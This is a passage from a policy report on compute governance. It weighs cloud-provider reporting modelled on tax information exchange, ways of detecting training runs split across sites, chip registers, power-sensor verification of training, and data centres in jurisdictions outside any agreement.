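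A customer's total can be too high or too low. A reseller that divides 5,000 accelerators among 50 small businesses looks like one very large customer to the cloud firm. A developer that rents through three resellers looks like three smaller customers. If both the cloud firm and the reseller report the same 5,000 accelerators, an agency that simply adds up the reports will count them twice.

The CRS avoids double counting by generally exempting accounts that belong to other financial institutions, which report their own customers. A compute law could similarly let the cloud firm name the reseller and leave the reseller to report its users, but the reseller would need the same duty to report. Otherwise the cloud firm would have to ask the reseller who its users were, and the reseller might not want to give its customer list to a supplier that could compete for the same business.

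Large rentals by foreign customers are already common. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold in the American rule of November 2026. The Japanese provider's report would name Tencent, but if the provider leased its building, the landlord's report would name only the provider.

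The Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power planned for Southeast Asia under contracts lasting five to seven years. A provider could easily report such a contract, but the customer would probably train many models over that time, so the contract's total compute would reveal little about any one of them.

### Recognising one model in several places

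Companies also train models across several data centres for reasons unrelated to avoiding regulators, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect this to become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity to one site. They call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge.

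An agency that adds up reports by customer could in principle handle distributed training, because all the rentals lead back to one organisation. Decentralised training may involve hundreds of contributors, so the agency would have no single customer whose rentals it could add up. No project had fully achieved decentralised training when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but startups had trained models with about 10 billion weights on machines on different continents. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size.

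Kryś and colleagues think a run split among providers might be recognisable from the amount of data each group of machines exchanges and the addresses it exchanges data with. But each provider sees only its own end of the exchange, so the researchers expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. They also warn that developers could probably disguise the pattern, and that work on identity checks and monitoring is not advancing fast enough.

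*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure. For reporting to work, nearly every provider that could host part of a large run would have to take part, but no one would need to control the infrastructure.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They make five assumptions:

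- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with one another or send them to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of names.
- A developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months, so a scheme that forces it to take three years or more has succeeded.

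Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. Each provider first compares a job's total operations, operations per second and internal network speed with set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds only some counts as potential training. They deliberately set the limit on total operations low, suggesting 10²⁴ for a legal threshold of 10²⁶. 130 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at full speed.

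In the second stage, software adds up a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, the regulator inspects the customer. In the example with three providers, every rental would exceed the first limit. A regulator enforcing the EU threshold would then inspect the developer if the rentals had followed one another, or if they had overlapped and exchanged enough data.

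Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through the ways a developer might divide or disguise its work. They did not test it on real or simulated jobs. They argue that dividing a run into successive jobs doesn't help the developer because the combined rate stays the same, and that simultaneous jobs have to exchange so much data that providers would notice. They acknowledge that the method fails in one case, if developers learn to train parts of a frontier model with almost no communication between the parts.

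The method would also produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want the limit on the rate to be low enough that a frontier model would take three or four years to train. For 10²⁶ operations in three years, that is:

10²⁶ ÷ 94,608,000 seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

About 1,070 H100s reach that rate at full speed, or about 800 if the period is four years. These numbers are close to the 758 H100s at which the American rule on remote access begins to apply. A chatbot company with 2,000 H100s would be flagged even if it never trained anything. Seferis and Fist accept such mistakes because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training, but many more can afford a thousand accelerators.

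Two of the assumptions are also weaker than they look. Many smaller providers could host part of a frontier run, and they would all have to report, even though fewer than ten providers may be able to host a whole one. The software starts from a customer identifier, so it combines only jobs that providers have already traced to the same customer. If resellers or subsidiaries appear under their own identifiers, the software will treat their jobs as unrelated.

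An agency that knows who the customer is could avoid the failure that Seferis and Fist describe by adding up all the customer's rentals, whether or not the machines communicated. The sum would still be an upper limit on the compute used in any of the customer's training runs on those machines. The agency would have to question more innocent customers, but it wouldn't need to infer anything from network traffic.

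### How small the pieces could be

Adding up a customer's compute works only if the separate rentals are large enough for providers to report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that buys its own chips and spreads them over many sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. A proposed international agreement would require owners to register anything larger. The simulation allowed up to about two years for training over ordinary internet connections.

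| Training total reached | Estimated cost of hardware | Conventional training that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold without owning a site large enough to require registration. But the extra cost grows quickly with scale. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would spend about three times as much as it would in a single data centre. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it would spend billions on a model that a conventional developer could match with about a fifth of the computing.

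The largest estimates are the least certain, because Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments that trained at most 16 copies at once of models with at most 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures doubtful above 10²⁶ FLOP.

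If a developer could rent compute in pieces as small as sixteen H100s, which fill only two ordinary servers, providers would need a very low reporting threshold to catch it. Providers would then have to report a great many small businesses and university groups.

Rahman rates monitoring by internet companies as very unlikely to work, while Seferis and Fist rely partly on data traffic. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a cloud provider knows which machines belong to a customer and what else they are doing, whereas an internet company sees only encrypted data on a line. Rahman has more confidence in a registry that tracks where chips are, inspections at short notice, and a limit on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. The memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ run by roughly half and require about five times as many sites. If a cloud provider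 reports the type and number of chips, the agency can work out their memory.

More sites also mean more people who know about them. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, predicts that a secret network kept under the memory limit would need tens of thousands of machines, plus technicians to visit them. Rahman recommends rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty.

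Rahman also suggests auditing organisations suspected of hiding purchases of computing hardware, much as investigators look for deposits split to avoid a bank's reporting limit. Audits could work for rentals too. If a developer rented from a dozen providers, its bank statements would list payments to all of them, even if no provider had reported the developer.

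## Firms and states that run their own data centres

An agency that adds up cloud providers' reports will still miss the machines that companies, armies and national laboratories run for themselves. The owners could report their own computing, but that would be more like filing a tax return than like a bank reporting on its customers. Tax authorities have good evidence on how much it matters whether people report on themselves or someone else reports on them.

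### Income that nobody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority picked half of them at random for a thorough audit and did not audit the rest. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income.

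The following year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening them with an audit. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither affected declarations of income that third parties reported, presumably because people had little room to understate it.

American figures show the same pattern. In *IRS releases 2022 tax gap projections* (2024), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated the 2022 "tax gap", the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time, at $696 billion, or about 15 per cent of the tax owed. This is still the latest figure because the IRS has delayed its next update. Taxpayers reported wages with 99 per cent accuracy, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The misreporting rate was about 55 per cent for income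 with little or no third-party reporting, such as much of what sole traders, farmers and landlords earn. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, attributes to such income $179 billion of the $381 billion in income tax that individuals avoided by underreporting.

The contrast between 1 and 55 per cent somewhat overstates what reporting achieves, because employers also withhold tax from wages. The IRS finds that compliance is highest where there is both reporting and withholding. The rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) points out in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS can't clearly separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes.

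The tax figures do not imply that AI developers would misreport 55 per cent of their computing. A plumber can leave cash income off a tax return without anyone noticing, but a company that trains a frontier model would find its computing harder to hide, because it has thousands of employees, outside investors and an enormous electricity bill. Corporations accounted for only $50 billion of the 2022 tax gap, although the IRS warns that its data on them are incomplete. A regulator could also examine every frontier developer each year, because there are so few. Even so, a legal duty to report honestly works much less well when nobody else holds the same information, as the tax figures show.

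According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, AI regulators in the European Union, the United States (under its revoked order) and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures from the developers themselves and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Who owns the machines

How much this gap matters depends on how much AI work developers do on their own machines, which is called self-hosting. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, based on financial filings, company statements about electricity use, and its own study of large data centres. It measures this in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The table below gives its estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

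| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly SpaceX's |

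By the middle estimates, the five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, of which OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.9 million, or 48 per cent. Complete reports from cloud providers would therefore have covered about half of the computing at the five companies regulators most want to know about. Regulators would have had to rely on Google, Meta and SpaceX to report the other half themselves.

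Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute is 10 to 15 per cent, and that these five companies together probably used less than half. On those figures, the three laboratories that mostly use their own companies' machines had between a fifth and a quarter of the world total.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most because of its TPUs, chips it designs itself. All but Oracle also develop their own AI models. Most of the world's AI compute therefore belongs to companies that could be reporting on their own use of part of it, but the ownership figures don't show how much each company rents out and how much it keeps for itself.

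There seems to be no comparable estimate for governments. Chinese companies, some of which the state controls, owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Subtracting their share and that of the five American companies leaves about 24 per cent for everyone else. That remainder must include SpaceX's large data centres, specialised cloud firms such as CoreWeave, and thousands of smaller buyers, so governments probably own a small part of it. But Epoch AI's data do not cover every chip, and armies have reasons to keep their purchases secret.

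The shares can also change quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A rule that covered only rented machines would give developers another reason to buy their own.

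### Counting a firm's own use as provision

Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to a company's use of its own machines. Google would then have to fill in the same form for DeepMind as for Anthropic, which rents machines from Google.

The extension is worth having. Without it, a cloud company could buy an AI developer and then stop reporting the developer's work. It would also require companies to keep standardised records of their internal use, which an investigator could later demand. Reporting a false figure would be an offence, which would give employees a reason to refuse if they were asked to do it.

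But the extension doesn't provide a second, independent record. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, both companies know how many Anthropic had and for how long, because one billed the other. A false report would need the help of both, or the other company's records would contradict it. But when DeepMind uses Google's chips, both sides answer to the same management. Google may well charge DeepMind for the chips in its internal accounts, but it can also revise those accounts.

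Tax authorities don't rely on the CRS to find out a bank's own income. The bank files a tax return like any other company, and outside auditors and tax inspectors check it. A developer that runs its own data centres would likewise be reporting on its own activity, so audits and inspections are more useful precedents than the CRS.

### Between renting and owning

Many arrangements fall somewhere between a developer that rents everything and one that owns everything.

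A cloud company with its own laboratory is an independent reporter for its outside customers but not for itself. The customers can help to close the gap, because their own records show how much they rented. If an agency also knows how many chips the company owns, it can subtract:

internal use = total capacity − capacity rented to others

Suppose a company owns chips equivalent to 3 million H100s, and its customers confirm that they rented 1.2 million. The agency can then work out, without relying on the company's word, that the company kept the other 1.8 million. But it still wouldn't know how much of that went to the AI laboratory and how much to other uses, such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's estimates have the same uncertainty. The top of its range for Google DeepMind is about 2.5 times the bottom, and for Meta's laboratory about 2.7 times, because outsiders can't tell how the parent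 companies divide their machines. For SpaceXAI the ratio is only about 1.3.

A developer may instead lease an entire data centre that someone else built for it. Whether a third party can still report on its compute use depends on who runs the machines. If the builder owns the accelerators, replaces the broken ones and monitors the network, it has the same records as any cloud provider. If it supplies only the building, power and cooling, and the developer brings its own chips, its records show little beyond electricity use. The builder's independence may be doubtful in both cases. A bank with a million depositors has little reason to risk its licence for one of them, but a company that borrowed billions to build a site for a single customer has a strong reason not to upset that customer. An agency would do well to ask for the lease and the chip invoices as well as the provider's report.

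A state-owned cloud is independent of its private customers and could report on them as an ordinary provider would. When the customer is a ministry or the armed forces, the state owns the provider, controls the customer and runs the agency that receives the report. The three have separate offices and staff, which may be enough for a government that wants to supervise its own departments but would not satisfy another government.

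### Exemptions for governments

The OECD's 2014 Common Reporting Standard (CRS) mostly leaves out public bodies. Government bodies, international organisations and central banks generally don't have to report as financial institutions, and banks don't have to report accounts that these bodies hold. If Brazil's central bank keeps reserves with a bank in Frankfurt, the German tax authority doesn't send Brazil a report about them.

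A public body loses the exemption for payments connected with the kind of commercial financial business that banks, custodians and insurers do. A government-owned savings bank that takes deposits from the public would normally have to report its foreign depositors. Otherwise a state could attract tax evaders by opening its own bank.

A compute standard with this limit would deal sensibly with state-owned clouds. A government data centre that rents accelerators to private developers would report those developers, while a weather service running its own forecasts would not have to report itself.

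Copying the main exemption would be much riskier. The tax version is meant to remove accounts that no tax office needs to see. It does little harm because central banks are not hiding taxable income, and governments seldom try to tax one another's reserves. In an agreement about AI, a military laboratory training a powerful model may be what the other side most wants to know about. The exemption would remove programmes that a rival government has no other way of watching, leaving the system to cover companies that governments can already regulate at home.

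For purely domestic rules, an exemption makes more sense. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry also doesn't need a cloud provider's report to learn what its own laboratory is doing. The case for copying the bankers' exemption therefore depends on whether the reports stay in the country or go abroad.

### Registers, electricity and inspections

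If nobody independent runs the machines, a regulator can look for someone independent who sold them, powered them or visited them.

A register of chips would record who owns each accelerator and where it is. The chip seller could report each sale, so information about how much hardware a company has would again come from a third party. A register of large clusters, like the one that the revoked American order began to create, would also record how the owner has connected the chips. Reporting by sellers works best for buyers of Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so the contract manufacturers that make them would have to report those. The register would still depend on owners to report resales, scrapped chips and moves between sites.

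Even a perfect register reveals little about how chips are used. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American laws, in about 29 days. It would have that capacity whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. But for a company that owns a few hundred chips, the register may be all that a regulator needs, because it shows that the company could not carry out a large training run.

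The power company is another outsider that could report on a firm's data centres. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing partly from the company's disclosures of its power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Estimating computing from electricity requires knowing which chips a company has, because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI's estimates work out at about 1,900 watts for each H100 equivalent in 2023 and about 1,100 in 2025. An agency that used the 2023 figure for 2025 would have underestimated OpenAI's computing by more than 40 per cent.

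Monthly electricity totals are also too coarse to reveal individual training runs at a large site. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier rental example would draw up to 14 megawatts and could train a model using four times the European Union's compute threshold. At a site that uses a gigawatt, they would account for at most 1.4 per cent of the total, and extra cooling in hot weather could easily hide that. A site with its own generators may also have no power company to ask. Energy data are more useful for finding large sites that their owners haven't declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared cameras could help too, because data centres give off a lot of heat.

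Inspectors can check a register by counting the chips at a site and reading their serial numbers. Finding out what the chips did last month is harder, because a finished training run leaves no mark on them. The inspectors would have to rely on the owner's logs, files the owner chose to keep, and interviews with staff. Tax audits give some idea of how much they might miss. When the IRS adjusts its audit results for evasion that its examiners probably missed, its estimate of underreporting by individuals rises from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to GAO. By that estimate, the examiners found only about half of the underreporting, even with legal powers and plenty of documents.

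A meter inside the chip could keep a record that the owner could not rewrite. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the H100's existing counters weak evidence if the owner is dishonest, because Nvidia built them for debugging and software can access them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Each block would allow work to continue only while the owner has a valid licence. Nobody has built a working version. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

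### Measuring power from outside

Sensors owned by the verifier (the regulator or foreign inspector who checks a site) could be available sooner. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested takes its readings from software on the machine. A cloud provider has little reason to falsify those readings, but a self-hosting developer controls the software and could send invented readings or replay old ones. A sensor clamped around a power cable does not rely on that software.

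In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three studies that autumn began to provide such rates.

In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the magnetic field created by the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, which the chip either ran or trained in one of three ways. The other 250 covered 25 conditions with no AI work, including an idle chip.

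Their classifier first determined whether a recording showed AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the current dips briefly when the chip writes the changed weights to memory, as its calculating circuits are less active then. Most of the useful signal changed slowly enough that keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference.

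The test involved one chip in one machine, so it doesn't show whether the method works on other hardware. The method also requires physical access to every accelerator the verifier wants to watch. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably also need to monitor the site continuously. A site with 100,000 accelerators would need 100,000 probes, or an agreement to sample a few at random.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single power meter could detect AI training across a whole facility. Accelerators that are training a model together draw less power each time they stop calculating to exchange results. This happens about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls regularly, a pattern that chatbot traffic does not produce.

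The rhythm of a real training run varies, because a hot or faulty chip can slow all the others. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method that navies developed for sonar and physicists use to search for gravitational waves. The software divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that follows a strong frequency without large jumps from one frame to the next. If the best path scores above a set level, the software classifies the readings as training.

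They tested this on simulated power readings from a facility, using 200 five-minute samples in which one training run dominated and 200 in which inference dominated. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of the inference samples, the software detected training 100 per cent of the time when the beat was fairly steady and 96 per cent when it wandered most. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A power company's billing meter typically records a total every 15 minutes or so, so the verifier would have to install its own meters at the facility's power input or on its racks.

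The study's weakness is that its readings were simulated. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part and have not compared it with a real chatbot service. The method also detects a regular beat in power use, whatever causes it, and large batches of inference or other scientific work may produce one. Some data centres may install batteries to smooth their demand for the benefit of the electricity grid, and large enough batteries would remove the beat. The verifier would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

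*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the November study, in which software learned to recognise the jobs that the operator had declared and raised an alarm at anything else, rather than learning what training looks like. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared jobs were reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

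The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training beforehand. On a separate day of recordings, it ran as a continuous monitor that sounded an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 of the training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds of the start. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

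One alarm is too few to establish a rate. Taken at face value, it would mean nearly three alarms a day for each accelerator, or about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 of them. A verifier could ignore most of these by responding only when many probes sound at once, as they would if a large training run began. Kimpson tested only one chip at a time, so this approach is untried.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the software flagged every window of it, which at least made the mistake obvious. The software learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings and uses a second set to decide how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. Including idle time only in the second set caused a worse and less obvious failure. The software set the threshold so high that it missed all 188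 episodes, and it raised no false alarms. When the recordings came from a single session, the software flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

The verifier must therefore record every permitted job on the operator's own hardware over several days, and be sure that no training takes place during the recordings. This requires the operator to grant a lot of access. A company that serves one model all day could manage that, but one that changes its models every week would have to keep letting the inspectors back in.

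| Study | Where the verifier's sensor goes | Other access it needs | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On the supply cables of each accelerator | Probably continuous monitoring on site | The chip is probably training a model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At the power input of a rack or the whole facility | Protection against tampering with the meter | Something at the site has a regular beat like training |
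| Kimpson | On the supply cables of each accelerator | Supervised recordings of all permitted work | The chip is doing something undeclared |

An operator can also disguise its training, usually at some cost in speed or efficiency, and in some tests disguise made detection considerably worse.

None of the three methods measures how much computing took place. Companies like Google and Meta train models openly and all the time, so detecting training at their sites gives the regulator no new information, but a false total could lead it to misjudge whether a model crosses a legal threshold. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power reading allows. The limit is loose, but Kimpson reports that it tightens sharply if the verifier can rerun the declared work and compare. Power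 sensors are therefore better suited to checking an owner's promise not to train at all than a promise to report how much training took place.

### What a state would accept for its own sites

A government can impose any of these measures on companies in its territory. They apply to its own laboratories and military sites only if it agrees to them, and it will consider what each one would reveal.

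Civilian sites are the easier case. Many governments already advertise the size of their national supercomputers, so they would lose little by registering them or publishing how much electricity the machines use. They could probably also accept visits from inspectors, particularly if other countries did the same.

If states disclose anything about their military computing, it will most likely be the number of accelerator chips they have. The United States and Russia exchanged figures on their deployed missiles and warheads for years under arms-control treaties, while keeping the designs secret. A chip count would be similar, although a state might give only a national total and refuse to list the sites. Other states could compare that total with chip makers' sales records if the reporting state did not control those makers.

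A meter at the edge of a site reveals more. Two readings a second are enough to show when the site is busy and perhaps when a large job starts and stops. Military commanders might not want a rival to know this during a crisis. A state might still accept a meter at a site it had promised to use only for inference, if its rival accepted one at an equivalent site. The verifier wouldn't need to enter the computer rooms.

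Probes on individual accelerators would be much harder to accept. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and weights of AI models, and to reconstruct users' text. A foreign inspector might use such a probe to copy the model a military was trying to protect. Slower sampling would presumably leak less, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier works almost as well with it, but somebody would have to show that the remaining signal was safe. Kimpson's method raises a further objection because it requires supervised recordings, for which a state would have to list every kind of AI work it does at the site.

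Writers on this subject most often choose nuclear inspections as their precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that sensors and chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering would be detectable. Kimpson points out that nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, which would suit sensors that sometimes raise false alarms. But the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers never had to open their weapons programmes to those inspectors. The countries with the most AI computing would be in a strong position to ask for the same exception.

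## Whether a data centre in a haven has any regulator to report to

Provider reports, chip registers and power meters all depend on a government with authority over the data centre. A haven is a jurisdiction that hosts data centres and declines to apply an international AI agreement to them. No such agreement exists yet, so no jurisdiction meets this definition. But tax authorities have long dealt with a similar problem, and the United States has begun using its control over chips to influence data centres in other countries.

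### Where a bank in a haven reports

Under the CRS, the bank in Singapore reports its South African depositor because Singaporean law requires it to. If Singapore had no such law, South African officials could not order the bank to report, since it is outside their jurisdiction. The haven's own authority must agree to collect the data and send it on. The depositor's tax residence then determines who receives it.

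Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), a bank's duty to report depends on where each branch is. A participating country's rules cover the local branches of foreign banks but not the foreign branches of its own banks. A London bank's branch in Singapore therefore reports to Singapore's authority, and its branch in a country outside the CRS reports to nobody. A compute standard that copied this rule would not cover a data centre that Microsoft built in a haven, even though the American government could easily give orders to Microsoft.

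The CRS partly makes up for this when money leaves the haven. If a professionally managed investment company in a non-participating jurisdiction opens an account with the bank in Singapore, the bank must find out who controls the company and report any of them who live in participating states. Compute used in the haven doesn't later pass through a participating institution in the same way, because a developer can train a model there and copy only the weights out. At two bytes a weight, the 300-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 600 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about eight minutes. A cloud provider elsewhere that later runs the model can't tell from the weights where it was trained.

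### Choosing a home state

Suppose a software company registered in Ireland rents 20,000 H100s in a haven. Its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in India. A company from the United Arab Emirates owns the data centre, and Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips. Four governments besides the haven's have some claim to a report.

If the customer is an Irish company, reporting to Ireland would be closest to how the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) works, and the provider can find the customer's address in the contract. But a developer can register a new company almost anywhere in a few days. If it registers one in the haven, the haven becomes the customer's home state and no other country receives the report.

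A parent company's headquarters is harder to move, and the Indian government can give orders to the people who run the whole group. The provider would have to trace the chain of ownership to identify the parent, which is easy for a well-known company and difficult for one owned by several investment funds. The Emirates has a claim because it has power over the building's owner, and the United States because it has power over the supply of chips, but neither has any special interest in what the Irish company is doing.

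Few governments need a bank's report on a depositor because she usually owes tax in no more than two states. If nobody reports her interest, South Africa loses the tax on it, but Brazil and Norway lose nothing and have no reason to want the report. By contrast, an AI model that helps criminals break into hospital computers could do damage in any country. If the provider reports to only one government, most of the countries at risk will not see the report.

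The home state may also support the activity being reported, unlike in tax cases. South Africa wants to collect money that its depositor would rather keep, but India might be pleased that an Indian company had trained a frontier model, and might have paid for some of the computing. The report would then go to a government that already knew about the model and did not want to restrain it.

The haven could send each report to several governments, or to an international body that kept the reports for all of them. Confidentiality might be an obstacle, though the file format would not. A report that lists a developer's chips and rental dates reveals roughly when its next large model will be ready, which would interest competitors and some armed forces. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, whereas the CRS sends most of its records to only one state.

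Since November 2023, American export law has required a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). This test determines who may receive American chips, so states would have to agree separately to use the location of a parent company's headquarters to decide who receives reports.

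### Three kinds of site

Which government could obtain a report from the haven depends largely on who owns the data centre and where its chips come from.

| Site in the haven | Possible recipient of a report | Lever that could compel it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by a US cloud company | A US agency | US law over the parent company | The haven can forbid the disclosure |
| Locally owned, with US chips | The haven's own agency, or a US agency as a condition of the chip licence | The threat to withhold chips | The site can go on using the chips it has |
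| Locally or state-owned, with chips outside US control | The haven's own agency, the chip maker's government, or the customers' governments | Trade and diplomatic pressure on the haven, or home-state law over the customers | Outsiders have little to check a report against |

The United States already has some power to obtain data that American cloud companies keep abroad. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails from a server in Ireland, and a federal appeals court sided with it in 2016. Congress responded with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. The Act covers legal orders for particular customers' data, so regular compute reports would need a new law. A haven could respond by forbidding disclosure, and the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's. Even if the company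 reported, the other governments at risk would learn only what the United States chose to pass on.

A locally owned site has no American parent company to receive such orders. If it uses American chips, however, the United States can refuse to supply more or set conditions for supplying them.

The United States claims authority under its export law over advanced chips made abroad with American technology or software. Morrison Foerster note that the latest version of this foreign direct product rule keeps its worldwide scope. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls. But the United States can't stop a shipment of Ascend chips from China to a state-owned data centre that buys nothing American. China could make reporting a condition of the sale, but the reports would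 then go to China.

Other governments could instead require their own companies to declare any computing they rent in the haven. American taxpayers already have to declare foreign accounts that hold more than $10,000 in total. But this relies on customers to report on themselves, which has the weakness seen in the tax figures. If the haven's government is both the owner and the customer, no other state can impose even this requirement, and checks on the site would need the haven's consent.

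Outsiders may not know that a locally owned site exists. In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for the OECD that maps AI computing by counting the places where major cloud companies offer it. The method should find most American-owned sites open to outside customers, but it would probably miss a small local provider.

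### How the United States made foreign banks report

The United States similarly lacked authority over foreign banks. Congress responded in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Under the act, foreign banks could either identify their American customers and report their accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), or lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends. The American payer would withhold the money and send it to the IRS.

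Withholding began in July 2014. It was a serious threat because most large banks hold American investments for themselves or their customers. A bank with no American investments still had reason to comply, since other banks would treat it as an outsider and might stop doing business with it.

Many banks could not agree to FATCA's demands because their home countries' privacy laws prohibited them from sending customers' details to a foreign government. The US Treasury therefore negotiated agreements with other governments. Under the more common type, the bank reports to its own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. More than 100 jurisdictions have made agreements of either type, and the OECD borrowed much of the design for the CRS. What began as one country's demand on private banks became an exchange between governments, in which the United States sends its partners less information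 than it receives.

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so FATCA did not need a new rule for deciding a taxpayer's home state. It asked banks to report US taxpayers to the United States.

### The American rule on remote access

The closest counterpart for computing is the interim final rule that the Commerce Department put into force on 19 November 2026. It took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Treasury, which runs FATCA through the IRS, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), they wanted to align controls on remote access with those on shipping the chips.

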